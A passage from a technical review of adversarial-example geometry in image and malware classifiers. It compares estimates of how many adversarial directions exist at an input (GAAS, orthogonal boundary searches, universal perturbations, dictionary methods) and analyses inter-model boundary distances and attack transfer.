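Most samples align far better with the gradient. If the weights are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the cosine is close to 0.87 for large $k$, so a perturbation of length 5 moves about 4.3 along the gradient, where 0.75 would be enough. Such samples are mostly the fast gradient step plus some sideways movement, so a 99% success rate gives little information about the other 43 dimensions. Consistent with this, the samples fooled the targets in 89% and 63% of cases, slightly less often than the single gradient-aligned step transferred (94% and 69%) and far more often than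 individual GAAS vectors did (56% and 15%). The comparison is rough because the transfer rates count only inputs on which the attack fooled the source, and the sampled rates may not.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that adversarial perturbations do not form a subspace, if only because the zero vector is not adversarial, and suggests a cone whose dimension varies with the budget. For a flat boundary at distance $m$, the directions that succeed at budget $\varepsilon$ are those within a certain angle of the shortest path to the boundary, and the cosine of that angle is $m/\varepsilon$. This cone extends into all $d$ dimensions, because tilting a successful direction slightly in any way leaves it successful. The GAAS count measures the cone's width as the number of mutually perpendicular vectors that fit inside it. If 25 vectors fit, the half-angle is at least 78.5 degrees.

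*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) repeats the older wording, citing an early observation that adversarial perturbations occupy a contiguous subspace with a dimension "on the order of tens at MNIST scale", which matches these counts. It uses this to suggest that adversarial training could search a small subspace instead of the whole input space. It also reports a kind of test that GAAS lacks. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the paper's own subspace cut the attack success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. The same test could show how many of the 44 GAAS dimensions matter. If the boundary is flat, removing the gradient direction alone should reduce attack success as much as removing all 44.

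### The same construction for a per-pixel budget

GAAS as first published works only for l2 budgets, and Tramèr and colleagues left the l-infinity case as an open problem. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* solves it with perturbations that change every pixel by +ε or −ε. Each perturbation is chosen to match the sign of the gradient on as many pixels as possible while staying orthogonal to the others.

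A simple attempt splits the pixels into $k$ blocks and changes one block at a time. The perturbations are orthogonal, but each one uses only a fraction $1/k$ of the attack's total strength. The solution uses regular Hadamard matrices, square tables of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal and all add up to $\sqrt k$. For $k$ = 4, each row has three entries of +1 and one of −1:

$$(-1,1,1,1),\quad (1,-1,1,1),\quad (1,1,-1,1),\quad (1,1,1,-1).$$

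Each perturbation is one row repeated across all the pixels and multiplied by the sign of the gradient and by ε. It agrees with the gradient's sign on three quarters of the pixels when there are four perturbations, and on 55% when there are 100. Some pixels affect the loss more than others, but if the pixels are shuffled at random, the expected rise in loss from each of $k$ perturbations is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1/\sqrt k$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This is $1/\sqrt k$ of the rise from the fast gradient sign method, the same fraction as in the l2 case, so the count for a flat boundary is again about $(\varepsilon/m)^2$, with $m$ now the l-infinity distance to the boundary.

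*Ensemble Adversarial Training* applies this method to Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, using 500 correctly classified images and at most 100 directions per image. For the ordinary network, the search found more than 50 orthogonal adversarial directions at 30% of the images. For a version hardened by adversarial training on single-step attacks, the search found no adversarial directions at about 80% of the images and 90 or more at most of the others, once the perturbation budget reached 10 of the 256 brightness levels.

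The zeros do not mean that those images are safe. At a budget of 16 levels, an ordinary single-step attack gave the hardened network a top-1 error rate of 26.6%, but adding a small random step before the gradient step raised this to 64.8%. Training had made the gradient at the image itself misleading, a problem known as gradient masking, and GAAS aligns all its vectors with that gradient. A low GAAS count can therefore result from either a misleading gradient or a distant boundary.

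The same caution applies when comparing defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) trains the members of an ensemble to have gradients that point in different directions, and uses the Hadamard version of GAAS to show that this ensemble has fewer orthogonal adversarial directions than an ordinary one. The paper interprets this as a lower-dimensional adversarial subspace. But averaging models whose gradients disagree also tends to shrink the ensemble's gradient, which moves a flat boundary further away and lowers the count without any change in dimension. The paper lists set sizes of 4, 25, 36 and 64, but no regular Hadamard matrix of order 25 exists, so 25 is probably a slip for 16.

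### Clipping and the loss of right angles

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, raise a different objection to the MNIST counts. Adding a GAAS vector to an image can push pixel values below 0 or above 1, so Tramèr and colleagues clipped the values back into that range before running the network. Clipping changes only some coordinates of a perturbation, which changes its direction, so orthogonal GAAS vectors may no longer be orthogonal after clipping.

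Paiton and colleagues measured the angles between the clipped vectors for 100 MNIST images and found no pair that was still exactly orthogonal. They conclude that the paper's claims about the dimension of adversarial and transferable subspaces rest on ill-defined subspaces. They plot the GAAS angles in a histogram but do not report an average. A 2018 study by He, Li and Song clipped a random basis of all 784 dimensions, and Paiton and colleagues describe the resulting angles as much smaller than 90 degrees.

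The lack of any exactly orthogonal pair is weak evidence by itself, since changing one pixel could break an exact right angle. The size of the effect matters more, and we can estimate it for random vectors. We assume that every pixel is either 0 or 1, which *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports is true of over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image. Clipping then removes every change that would push a pixel below 0 or above 1. The remaining changes all push pixels towards grey, so when two clipped perturbations change the same pixel, they change it in the same direction. If the entries of the two perturbations are independent and normally distributed, the cosine between the clipped versions is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, which is an angle of 71 degrees. Clipping also removes about half of each vector's squared length, so a perturbation of length 5 shrinks to about 3.5. Vectors built by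 GAAS are not random in this sense, and their angles after clipping depend on which rotation the program used.

A fall from 90 to 71 degrees would matter for the count. The limit of $1/\alpha^2$ in Lemma 1 comes from the right angles. For $k$ unit vectors that all have cosine $c$ with each other, the corresponding limit is

$$k\alpha^2 \le 1 + (k-1)\,c ,$$

which no longer restricts $k$ at all once $\alpha^2$ is at most $c$. With $c$ = 0.32, hundreds of vectors could each have a cosine of 0.56 with the gradient, where 25 orthogonal vectors can manage only 0.2. Whether clipping raised or lowered the published counts is less clear. The component that the clipped vectors share points towards grey and need not point along the gradient, and shorter perturbations fool a network less often. Paiton and colleagues measured angles and did not recompute the GAAS counts. Their own method avoids the problem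 by keeping pixel values in range during the search.

Clipping doesn't support the claim that the whole span is adversarial, either. It pushes random noise towards grey in the same way, so if that push were enough to fool the networks, random noise of the same size would fool them too. Clipping doesn't affect the DREBIN count, because the perturbations there flip separate groups of features between valid values. The 42 perturbations are therefore still orthogonal when they reach the network.

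## Other estimates of how many directions are adversarial

GAAS can count dozens of adversarial directions at a single flat boundary, because each of its vectors needs only a small component along the gradient. Paiton and colleagues use a stricter search. They look for the boundary point nearest to an image, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to both, and so on. Each new direction therefore has to reach the boundary without any component along the earlier ones.

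### A search that uses up each direction

Write $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ for the perturbations in the order the search finds them. At step $m$ the search minimises

$$\frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + \kappa\,\|\delta_m\|_2$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The first term favours perturbations that fool the network thoroughly, the second favours short ones, and a binary search sets the balance κ. The solver must also satisfy three constraints: a wrong class has the highest score, every pixel of $x + \delta_m$ stays between 0 and 1, and $\delta_m$ is perpendicular to all the earlier perturbations.

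On a linear model with two classes, an exact version of this search stops after finding one direction, because any movement perpendicular to the weight vector is parallel to the boundary.

The pixel limits do not change the answer, because the argument needs only a convex region. Suppose that the perturbations that fool a model form a convex region and that $\delta_1$ is the shortest of them. Every other perturbation δ in the region then satisfies

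$$\delta\cdot\delta_1 \;\ge\; \|\delta_1\|_2^2 ,$$

since otherwise a small move from $\delta_1$ towards δ would give a shorter perturbation inside the region. The right-hand side is positive, so nothing in the region is perpendicular to $\delta_1$. A half-space cut down by pixel limits is still convex, and the count stays at one.

In a linear model with ten classes, the perturbations that make a given wrong class outscore the correct one form a convex region. There are nine such regions at each input, and each can supply at most one direction, so the search finds at most nine. More generally, if the perturbations that fool a classifier form a union of $N$ convex pieces, an exact search returns at most $N$ directions. If the search keeps finding new directions, the boundary bends or folds around the input. A spherical boundary centred on the input would give as many directions as there are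 pixels, all at the same distance.

In practice the search is inexact, because its objective trades length against loss and the solver may settle on a local optimum. On a two-class linear model, if the first vector were 10 degrees away from the weight vector, a second direction orthogonal to it could still cross the boundary, but only at 5.8 times the shortest distance. Finding many directions is therefore better evidence of a curved boundary when the later vectors are not much longer than the first.

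### Fifty directions at every CIFAR-10 image

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Paiton and colleagues took 100 test images, ten from each class, and two copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. One copy was trained normally and the other adversarially, with an l2 budget of 0.5. For each of the 100 images, the search found 50 perpendicular directions, the limit at which they stopped it, so it might have found more.

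The table gives each network's accuracy when the attacker moves images by a fixed l2 length along the first or the tenth direction.

| Length of the perturbation | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, first direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
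| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, alters each by only about one brightness level out of 255. Dividing the accuracies at this length by the accuracy on clean images gives counts out of the 100 test images. The first direction fails to cause an error on 2 images and the tenth on 11, so for most images the tenth direction is nearly as good as the first.

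A single flat boundary could produce these numbers only if the search for the shortest adversarial perturbation often returned one more than a quarter longer than necessary. With ordinary training, 54 of the 100 images are still classified correctly after a step of 0.1 along the first direction, and 89 are misclassified after a step of 0.25 along the tenth. Both are true of at least 43 images. Ten perpendicular perturbations no longer than 0.25 can all reach a flat boundary only if it lies within 0.25/√10, or 0.079, of the image, but the search found nothing under 0.1 at those images. The 50 directions also share only nine wrong classes, so at least one class must account for six or more of them, whereas a linear model would allow only one per class.

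Adversarial training moves the boundary away in every direction, and by proportionally more than the first column of figures would suggest. With perturbations of length 0.5, the adversarially trained network still correctly classifies 72 of the 100 images along the first direction and 96 along the tenth. But the number of adversarial directions found stays at 50 for this network too, because the search accepts a perturbation of any length that fits in the pixel range. The perturbations become noticeable to a person from about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one. In one published example, a ship could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, so it is doubtful whether the network has made a mistake.

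### Between the directions

Fifty perpendicular directions could each reach the decision boundary even if the directions between them did not. To test for this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the first $n$ perturbations, for increasing $n$, and searched along each for the boundary. They drew the coefficients from a normal distribution, so a direction and its opposite were equally likely. This samples the span more fairly than any method that combines the perturbations only with positive weights.

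The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary stays close to an image throughout large, continuous subspaces, rather than only in isolated pockets. Occasionally, though, the boundary was much further away between two of the directions they found than along either one.

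These distances exclude every random direction that left the valid pixel range before the label changed. In the larger subspaces, this removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded directions are likely to be those with the most distant boundaries, so the averages are probably too low. For the adversarially trained network, at least 60% of the random directions still reached a boundary within the pixel range. A single flat boundary can be reached along at most half of all directions, so several boundaries, or a curved one, must surround the image.

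Paiton and colleagues also measured the decision boundary's curvature directly. At a point on a surface in many dimensions, each principal curvature is the amount of bending along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and on a flat surface they are all zero. The networks in this experiment used a smooth activation function because the creases of a ReLU network have no well-defined curvature. Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary bent more within the subspaces that the search had found than within random ones, and adversarial training flattened it. They also tested earlier papers' curvature formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is one divided by the radius, and the results were often wrong by orders of magnitude.

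### Fewer directions on MNIST

On MNIST the same search gave a much weaker result, finding fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 test images, even with no limit on perturbation length. The perturbations it found soon became long. On the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 2 cut accuracy to 1.77% along the first direction but only to 93.55% along the tenth. At length 6, accuracy along the tenth direction was still 16.55%.

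Paiton and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the images, whose pixels are mostly at one end of the valid range. Many adversarial examples lie in a thin layer between the decision boundary and the edge of that range. In the ordinary network's six-dimensional subspaces, about 90% of random directions reach the pixel limits before the decision boundary.

The stricter search's result bears on the average of 44 adversarial directions that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST using GAAS. The two results do not directly conflict, because the searches were run on different networks. But the stricter search found a few short directions followed by much longer ones, which is roughly what a nearly flat boundary would produce, and such a boundary could also explain the 44 directions. The evidence that a boundary surrounds the input in dozens of directions comes from CIFAR-10.

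### The effect of training and architecture

Paiton and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 measurements on a WideResNet-70-16, a deeper and wider network. With ordinary training, its distances and curvatures hardly differed from those of the ResNet-50. With adversarial training, the WideResNet had somewhat larger distances, which fits its higher accuracy under attack. Both differences were small compared with the gap between ordinary and adversarial training. On MNIST, five networks with different random starting weights had similar distances for any given image, and the distances varied more between images than between networks.

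The comparison between architectures is narrow, since both networks are residual convolutional networks. It also compares only statistics, and two models can have identical distances without sharing any directions, as linear models with perpendicular weight vectors do. The results make transfer more plausible, but Paiton and colleagues did not try one network's perturbations on the other, which would be necessary to find out whether the ResNet and the WideResNet share their 50 directions.

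### Directions pooled over many images

Each count so far is for a single image. A network could have 50 adversarial directions at each image with none shared between images, or one direction that is adversarial at every image. Pooling the directions from many images distinguishes these cases. A direction that recurs across images may also recur across models.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced single perturbations that change a network's answer on most images of a dataset. The algorithm goes through a set of images, which need not be large, and builds up a perturbation $v$. Whenever $v$ fails to fool the network on an image, it finds the smallest extra change that would move the image across the decision boundary, adds it to $v$, and shrinks the result to fit the size limit if necessary. A perturbation computed on one network also fooled others. The one for VGG-19,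 a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, fooled each of the other networks tested on more than half of the images.

To explain why such perturbations exist, the same paper finds the shortest perturbation that changes each image's label, which points to the nearest part of the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it there. It scales these vectors to length 1, stacks them as the columns of a matrix and computes the singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. For a two-class linear model, only one singular value is above zero because all the columns are parallel, and for a ten-class linear model, at most nine are above zero.

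On CaffeNet, another ImageNet network, the singular values fell off much faster than those of random vectors, so the boundary normals at different images are strongly correlated. The paper then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the top 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used to compute them. This changed the label of about 38% of the images, compared with about 10% for an unrestricted random vector of the same length. The singular values decline gradually without dropping to zero, so 100 is the test's cutoff and not the dimension of the shared space. The test used only one network, so the evidence that the directions carry over between models comes from the universal perturbations themselves.

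Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, go down to one dimension. They fix a single direction for all images and let the size of the step vary from image to image. A simplified version of this attack shows how principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, enters the problem. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at image $i$ and $v$ a unit vector, and suppose the attacker moves image $i$ by $c_i v$ at a cost of $c_i^2/2$. To first order the loss rises by $c_i\, g_i\cdot v$, so the best step is $c_i = g_i\cdot v$, and the total gain over all images is

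$$\tfrac12\sum_i (g_i\cdot v)^2 .$$

The vector $v$ that maximises this is the leading principal component of the gradients, computed without subtracting their mean. On several image datasets, Choi and Farnia found that their directions transferred better between networks than standard universal perturbations. Because $c_i$ can be negative, perturbations along the same line can move some images one way and others the opposite way, which a fixed universal perturbation can't do.

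### Learned sets of shared directions

Between one universal direction and a separate perturbation for every image lies a compromise, in which a small set of shared directions serves as building blocks. Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, write the perturbation for image $i$ as $Dv_i$, where the columns of the matrix $D$ are the shared directions and $v_i$ is a list of weights. They learn both together by minimising, over all images,

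$$\lambda_1\|v_i\|_1 + \lambda_2\|Dv_i\|_2^2 + H\big(f(x_i + Dv_i),\,t_i\big).$$

The first term pushes most of the weights to zero, and the second keeps the perturbation small. $H$ is the loss for moving the network's prediction towards a wrong label $t_i$, here the network's second most likely label. To attack a new image, the attacker keeps $D$ fixed and learns only the weights.

One experiment used eight directions, learned from 128 CIFAR-10 images on a small LeNet, a convolutional network that reached only 62.8% accuracy on clean images. Perturbations for another 128 images typically needed only a few of the eight. The perturbation for one frog image, for example, combined two of them, with weights of 0.63 and −0.78.

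Frecon and colleagues report that their attack balances perturbation size and success rate better than both universal attacks and attacks computed separately for each image. The advantage over individual attacks can't reflect a real benefit of shared directions, because an individual attack can choose any perturbation, including those built from the eight directions. A well-tuned individual attack should therefore do at least as well at the same size. The individual attacks in the comparison probably ran with settings that kept their perturbations too small.

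The number eight is also a design choice and not a measurement of the network, because they note that changing it would move the method towards either a universal attack or an image-specific one. They attacked one network and did not test transfer. Preliminary experiments, whose results they left out, suggested that the learned patterns depend on the network's architecture as well as on the dataset.

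Later work on the same idea found that the directions carry over well to other architectures, although the remark about architecture suggests they should carry over poorly. A second paper titled *Adversarial Dictionary Learning* built perturbations from a learned set of directions, and these perturbations transferred very well across architectures. In *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024) observe that attacks fitted to one image struggle to transfer, while universal attacks succeed less often. Their method, LIMANS, builds each image's perturbation from universal directions, and its attacks transferred well on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These findings are still compatible with that remark, because two networks can favour visibly different patterns that overlap enough for an attack to work on both.

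In *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, Liu and Canu (2025) use a greedy algorithm to build an adversarial space one direction at a time, again on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They find that the space learned on one network transfers to other networks, and that the space learned on an ordinary network is contained in the one learned on a robust network. They take this to mean that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

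That conclusion fits the theorems of Charles and colleagues, in which the training data alone determine a direction that fools every linear separator. But transfer between networks cannot establish it, because networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 data often also share convolutional layers, training algorithms and data augmentation, any of which could make their directions similar. A sharper test would change the data and hold the rest fixed. Liu and Canu also pass each combination of directions through a nonlinear projection, so a finished perturbation need not lie in the span of the learned directions. The number of directions is therefore a weaker guide to the dimension of the adversarial space, much as clipping complicates the GAAS counts.

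### Attacks from many source models

Researchers can also test how far adversarial directions overlap by training a model to resist attacks from a few sources and checking whether it resists attacks from the others. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) did this in *PUBDEF* to build a defence. For each of three datasets, they collected 24 public classifiers and 11 attack algorithms, giving 264 combinations of source and attack.

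Their first experiment used four CIFAR-10 source models and a single attack. They trained four defended models, each against perturbations from one source. Each did well against the source it was trained on, but if an attacker and a defender both chose their models optimally, average accuracy would be only 73.0%. A single model trained against all four sources was 90.4% to 96.3% accurate against each. If one small set of directions had accounted for the attacks from every source, training against any one source should have given most of this protection.

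Still, a few source models were enough for the final CIFAR-10 defence. It trained against four, one each from ordinary training, adversarial training with an l-infinity budget, adversarial training with an l2 budget, and training to resist image corruptions. It kept 88.6% accuracy against the most damaging of the combinations, where an undefended model fell to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues also considered choosing sources by architecture or data augmentation, and found that the training procedure mattered most.

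The simplest reading is that perturbations from public models fall into a few families, which overlap a good deal internally and less with each other, and that training separates the families more than architecture does. Paiton and colleagues likewise found that the distance and curvature of the boundary depend more on training than on architecture. The evidence from the defence is indirect, since a network can learn to resist new attacks even if they don't share a precise set of directions with the old ones.

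### Local intrinsic dimensionality

One further estimate uses the word "dimension" for something else. Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how quickly the number of data points around a given point grows with distance. If the points nearby fill a $d$-dimensional sheet, the number within distance $r$ grows like $r^d$. With $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ as the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, the usual estimate of $d$ is

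$$\hat d = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

A 2018 study by Ma, Li and colleagues computed local intrinsic dimensionality from the activations in a network's hidden layers. Adversarial examples tended to have higher values than normal images, and a detector trained on these values could identify them. The measure describes how the data are spread around an adversarial example, not how many directions lead from a normal image to the decision boundary, so it isn't comparable to the figures of 44 from GAAS and 50 from Paiton and colleagues.

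Lu, Chen and Yu tested the method again in 2018 and found that the detector's performance was very sensitive to how confidently the network misclassified the adversarial examples. The detector also worked poorly on examples made on a different network. This second finding is more damaging to a theory of transfer, because the estimate was least useful on the examples that carry over between models.

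### The estimates compared

| Work | What the number counts | Result | Models | Transfer between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Perpendicular directions at one image that lean towards the gradient and succeed within a budget | 44 on average for fully connected networks, 15 for convolutional ones | Small MNIST networks | Measured: 25 and 2 directions also fooled the target |
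| Paiton and colleagues | Successive nearest boundary points at one image, each perpendicular to the earlier ones | At least 50 on CIFAR-10; under 30 for most MNIST images | ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10; MNIST networks | Not measured |
| *Universal adversarial perturbations* | Main directions among boundary normals pooled over images | Fast decline in singular values; 100 directions used in a test | CaffeNet on ImageNet | Measured for universal perturbations, not for the 100 directions |
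| Choi and Farnia | One direction for all images, with a free step size | 1, by design | Image classifiers on several datasets | Better than standard universal perturbations |
| Frecon and colleagues | Shared directions that combine into a perturbation for each image | 8, chosen in advance | LeNet on CIFAR-10 | Not measured |
| Patracone and colleagues | Shared directions, as above | Shared directions suffice to build perturbations for single images | Networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Reported as strong |
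| Liu and Canu | Shared directions, added greedily | An ordinary network's space lies inside a robust network's | Networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | The learned space carries over to other networks |
| Ma, Li and colleagues | Growth in the number of neighbouring points with distance | Higher near adversarial examples | Hidden layers of image classifiers | Lu, Chen and Yu found the estimate ineffective on transferred examples |

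## Distances between the decision boundaries of different models

Whether an attack on one model also fools another depends on how much further away the other model's boundary lies, not on the number of adversarial directions at the input. Tramèr and colleagues measured this extra distance for three types of model and concluded that different models' boundaries usually lie closer to each other than to the data, even in directions unrelated to attacks.

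### Three directions from each test point

Nobody can compare two boundaries everywhere in a space of 784 dimensions, so Tramèr and colleagues compared them along three lines from each test point $x$. Each line runs towards some other point $x'$, in the direction of the unit vector

$$d = \frac{x' - x}{\|x' - x\|_2}.$$

- In the legitimate direction, $x'$ is the nearest test point that belongs to a different class.
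- In the adversarial direction, $x'$ is an adversarial example computed on the source model with an l2 budget of 5.
- In the random direction, $x'$ is a uniformly random point of the input space that the source model labels differently from $x$.

The minimum distance of a model $f$ along $d$ is the length of the shortest step that changes the model's answer:

$$\text{MinDist}_d(f, x) = \min\{\varepsilon > 0 : f(x + \varepsilon d) \neq f(x)\}.$$

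Tramèr and colleagues found it with a line search, which lengthens the step by 0.05 at a time until the label changes. Despite its name, this is the distance along one chosen direction and not the shortest distance to the boundary, which may be smaller. The inter-boundary distance between a source $f_1$ and a target $f_2$ is the difference

$$\text{InterDist}_d(f_1, f_2, x) = |\text{MinDist}_d(f_1, x) - \text{MinDist}_d(f_2, x)|.$$

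The source model determines the adversarial and random directions, and the line search tests both models along them. The search overestimates each minimum distance by at most 0.05, so the difference between the two models' distances at any one input is off by less than 0.05.

Moving in the random direction mostly fades the digit, because most MNIST pixels are fully blank or fully inked, while a uniformly random image is grey noise. If every pixel of $x$ is 0 or 1, each random direction lies about 30 degrees from the direction that turns the image uniformly grey, and any two random directions lie only about 41 degrees apart. Two unrelated directions in 784 dimensions would be close to perpendicular. Agreement between models in the random direction therefore mainly means that they stop classifying a fading digit correctly at about the same point, which is weaker than agreement in arbitrary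 directions.

### Results on digits and Android applications

Tramèr and colleagues compared a logistic regression model, a support vector machine and the fully connected network with four hidden layers. They used each in turn as the source, with all three types of model as targets, and averaged the distances over the whole test set.

On MNIST, the source model's boundary was nearest in the adversarial direction, further in the legitimate direction and furthest in the random direction. For most model pairs and directions, the average inter-boundary distance was smaller than the average minimum distance. With logistic regression as the source, for example, its boundary was at a distance of about 4 in the legitimate direction, while the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from it.

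They reached the same conclusions on DREBIN, the Android data, and when they measured distances in the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The l1 results add little independent evidence, because switching norms along a fixed direction multiplies both models' distances by the same number. The ratio between the gap and the minimum distance therefore does not change at any input. Switching norms can change only the choice of directions and the weight of each input in the average.

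On DREBIN, the line search did not round features to 0 or 1, because rounding would have made the steps too coarse. Most of the points it tested therefore have fractional features, such as a permission set to 0.3, and do not correspond to any application. The DREBIN distances describe the models' functions, not how many features a malware author would have to change.

The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger inter-boundary distances in the adversarial direction when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues say the likely cause is its one-versus-rest design, which trains a separate two-class separator for each digit against all the others and so gives the attacker a different optimisation problem. They report no test of this explanation. One possible mechanism is that an attack on a single separator only lowers the correct digit's score, whereas the gradient of logistic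 regression also raises the scores of competing digits.

Every comparison used the same three models, so making the support vector machine the source changed only the direction in which distance was measured, not the boundaries. Two boundaries can thus lie close together along one model's attack direction and far apart along the other's.

### The test with adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the measurements with an undefended network as the source and an adversarially trained network as the target. The gap between the boundaries grew in all three directions. In the adversarial direction, the average gap rose from 0.32 with an undefended target to 0.63 with the defended one.

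The source model's boundary was on average 1.64 away in that direction. Adding the two averages gives 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 as the perturbation needed to fool the defended network, well below the budget of 5. They concluded that the defence had left the boundary in roughly the same place and mainly damaged the gradient that a white-box attacker relies on.

This conclusion concerns the defences of 2017. It is also based only on the distances, because Tramèr and colleagues do not report a transfer rate for this pair of networks. They also do not state the perturbation size or norm they used in adversarial training.

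### From a gap to an angle

For flat boundaries, an inter-boundary distance can be converted into an angle. Suppose the source's boundary lies at distance $m$ from an input along the shortest path, and the target's boundary has the same shortest distance but is tilted by an angle θ. Along the source's shortest path, the target's boundary is $m/\cos\theta$ away, so the gap is

$$m\left(\frac{1}{\cos\theta} - 1\right), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \cos\theta = \frac{m}{m + \text{gap}} .$$

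With $m = 1.64$, a gap of 0.32 corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees and a gap of 0.63 to about 44 degrees. Both angles are substantial, but much smaller than the nearly 90 degrees between unrelated directions.

The angles depend heavily on the assumption of equal distances. A defence may also push the boundary outwards without tilting it, and we cannot tell the two effects apart from the gap. The table gives the angle that produces each gap for different shortest distances to the target's boundary, assuming that the source's boundary comes first along the path.

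| Shortest distance to the target's boundary | Angle for a gap of 0.32 | Angle for a gap of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 59° | 64° |
| 1.64 | 33° | 44° |
| 1.96 | 0° | 30° |
| 2.27 | impossible | 0° |

In the last row, the defended network's boundary is parallel to the source's and 38% further away, so the defence has made the network harder to attack directly. In the second row, the defence has only rotated the boundary, so a white-box attacker doesn't need a larger perturbation than before.

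Real decision boundaries also curve. Paiton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the boundary bends more between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. Treating the boundary as flat is therefore likely to be less accurate in the adversarial direction than in the legitimate one.

### What the averages hide

The sum 2.27 is an average, so a perturbation of that size does not fool the target at every input. The same average gap can also produce very different transfer rates. Suppose the source's boundary is always 1.64 away. If the target's boundary is 0.32 farther at every input, an attack of size 1.9 never transfers. If the gap is instead 0.1 at 90% of inputs and 2.3 at the rest, the average is still 0.32, but the attack transfers at 90% of inputs.

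The averages set a lower limit on transfer at a budget of 5. At each input, the distance to the target's boundary is at most the source's distance plus the gap, so the target's average distance is at most 2.27. Since distances cannot be negative, the target's boundary can be 5 or more away for at most 2.27/5, or 45%, of inputs. A step of 5 in the source's adversarial direction therefore reaches the defended network's boundary for at least 55% of inputs, and the undefended target's boundary for at least 61%. Actual transfer may be far more frequent, as with the earlier pair of fully connected networks, where it was 94%. The limit assumes that the target's prediction doesn't change back to the original one beyond the boundary.

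A full curve would contain more information than an average. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make this argument about robustness in *Adversarial Frontiers*, since researchers usually report accuracy under attack at a single budget. Two models' accuracy curves can cross as the budget changes, so the more robust model at one budget may be the weaker one at another. When they varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. For transfer, a similar curve would show, for each budget, the share of inputs that lie within that distance of both models' boundaries.

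Scionis and colleagues also note that any distance an attack finds is an upper limit on the shortest distance to the boundary, because a stronger attack might find a shorter path. The source network's true robustness may therefore be lower than 1.64. This does not affect the gap along a given direction, which the line search measures directly.

### Directions that never meet the other boundary

In the adversarial and random directions, the minimum distance to the source model's boundary always exists, because the source labels $x'$ differently from $x$. The target model's label may not change anywhere along the same line. For two linear models, the distance to the target's boundary along the source's adversarial direction grows without limit as the angle between their weight vectors approaches 90 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, the attack moves the input away from the target's boundary.

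Tramèr and colleagues' formula assigns no value when the line never meets the target's boundary, and they do not explain how they handled this case. The choice could easily change the average gap by more than the effects they measured. Suppose the gap is 0.2 at 95% of inputs, and the line never meets the target's boundary at the other 5%. If we leave those inputs out, the average gap is 0.2. If we stop the search at a distance of 10 and record that as the target's distance, the average becomes about 0.6. That difference is larger than the rise from 0.32 to 0.63 that they attribute to adversarial training.

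*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes the same problem in a practical attack. The attacker sees only the target's labels and uses a surrogate model to help find a direction along which the target's boundary is close. A direction that reaches a given wrong class in the target may not reach that class in the surrogate, because the two models' boundaries differ in shape and extent. The attack therefore accepts another wrong class in the surrogate. If it finds none near the expected distance, it searches along the direction for the first wrong class at any distance up to 200.

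The inter-boundary distance also measures only where a model's prediction changes, not which label it changes to. Two models may change their predictions after the same step but predict different wrong labels. Adversarial training can make such differences more likely, because it changes which wrong classes lie near an image. For most classes, Paiton and colleagues found that images had a wider mix of nearby wrong classes in their adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in the ordinary one.

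### A budget three times the minimum

The budget of 5 is about three times the average distance of 1.64 to the source's boundary, so a typical attack goes far past that boundary. This overshoot lets an attack transfer between models whose boundaries are not especially similar. The table gives the largest gap and angle at which an attack of each size still transfers, again assuming flat boundaries with equal shortest distances of 1.64.

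| Budget | Multiple of the minimum distance | Largest gap | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.04 | 0.06 | 15° |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.36 | 35° |
| 2.5 | 1.52 | 0.86 | 49° |
| 5 | 3.05 | 3.36 | 71° |

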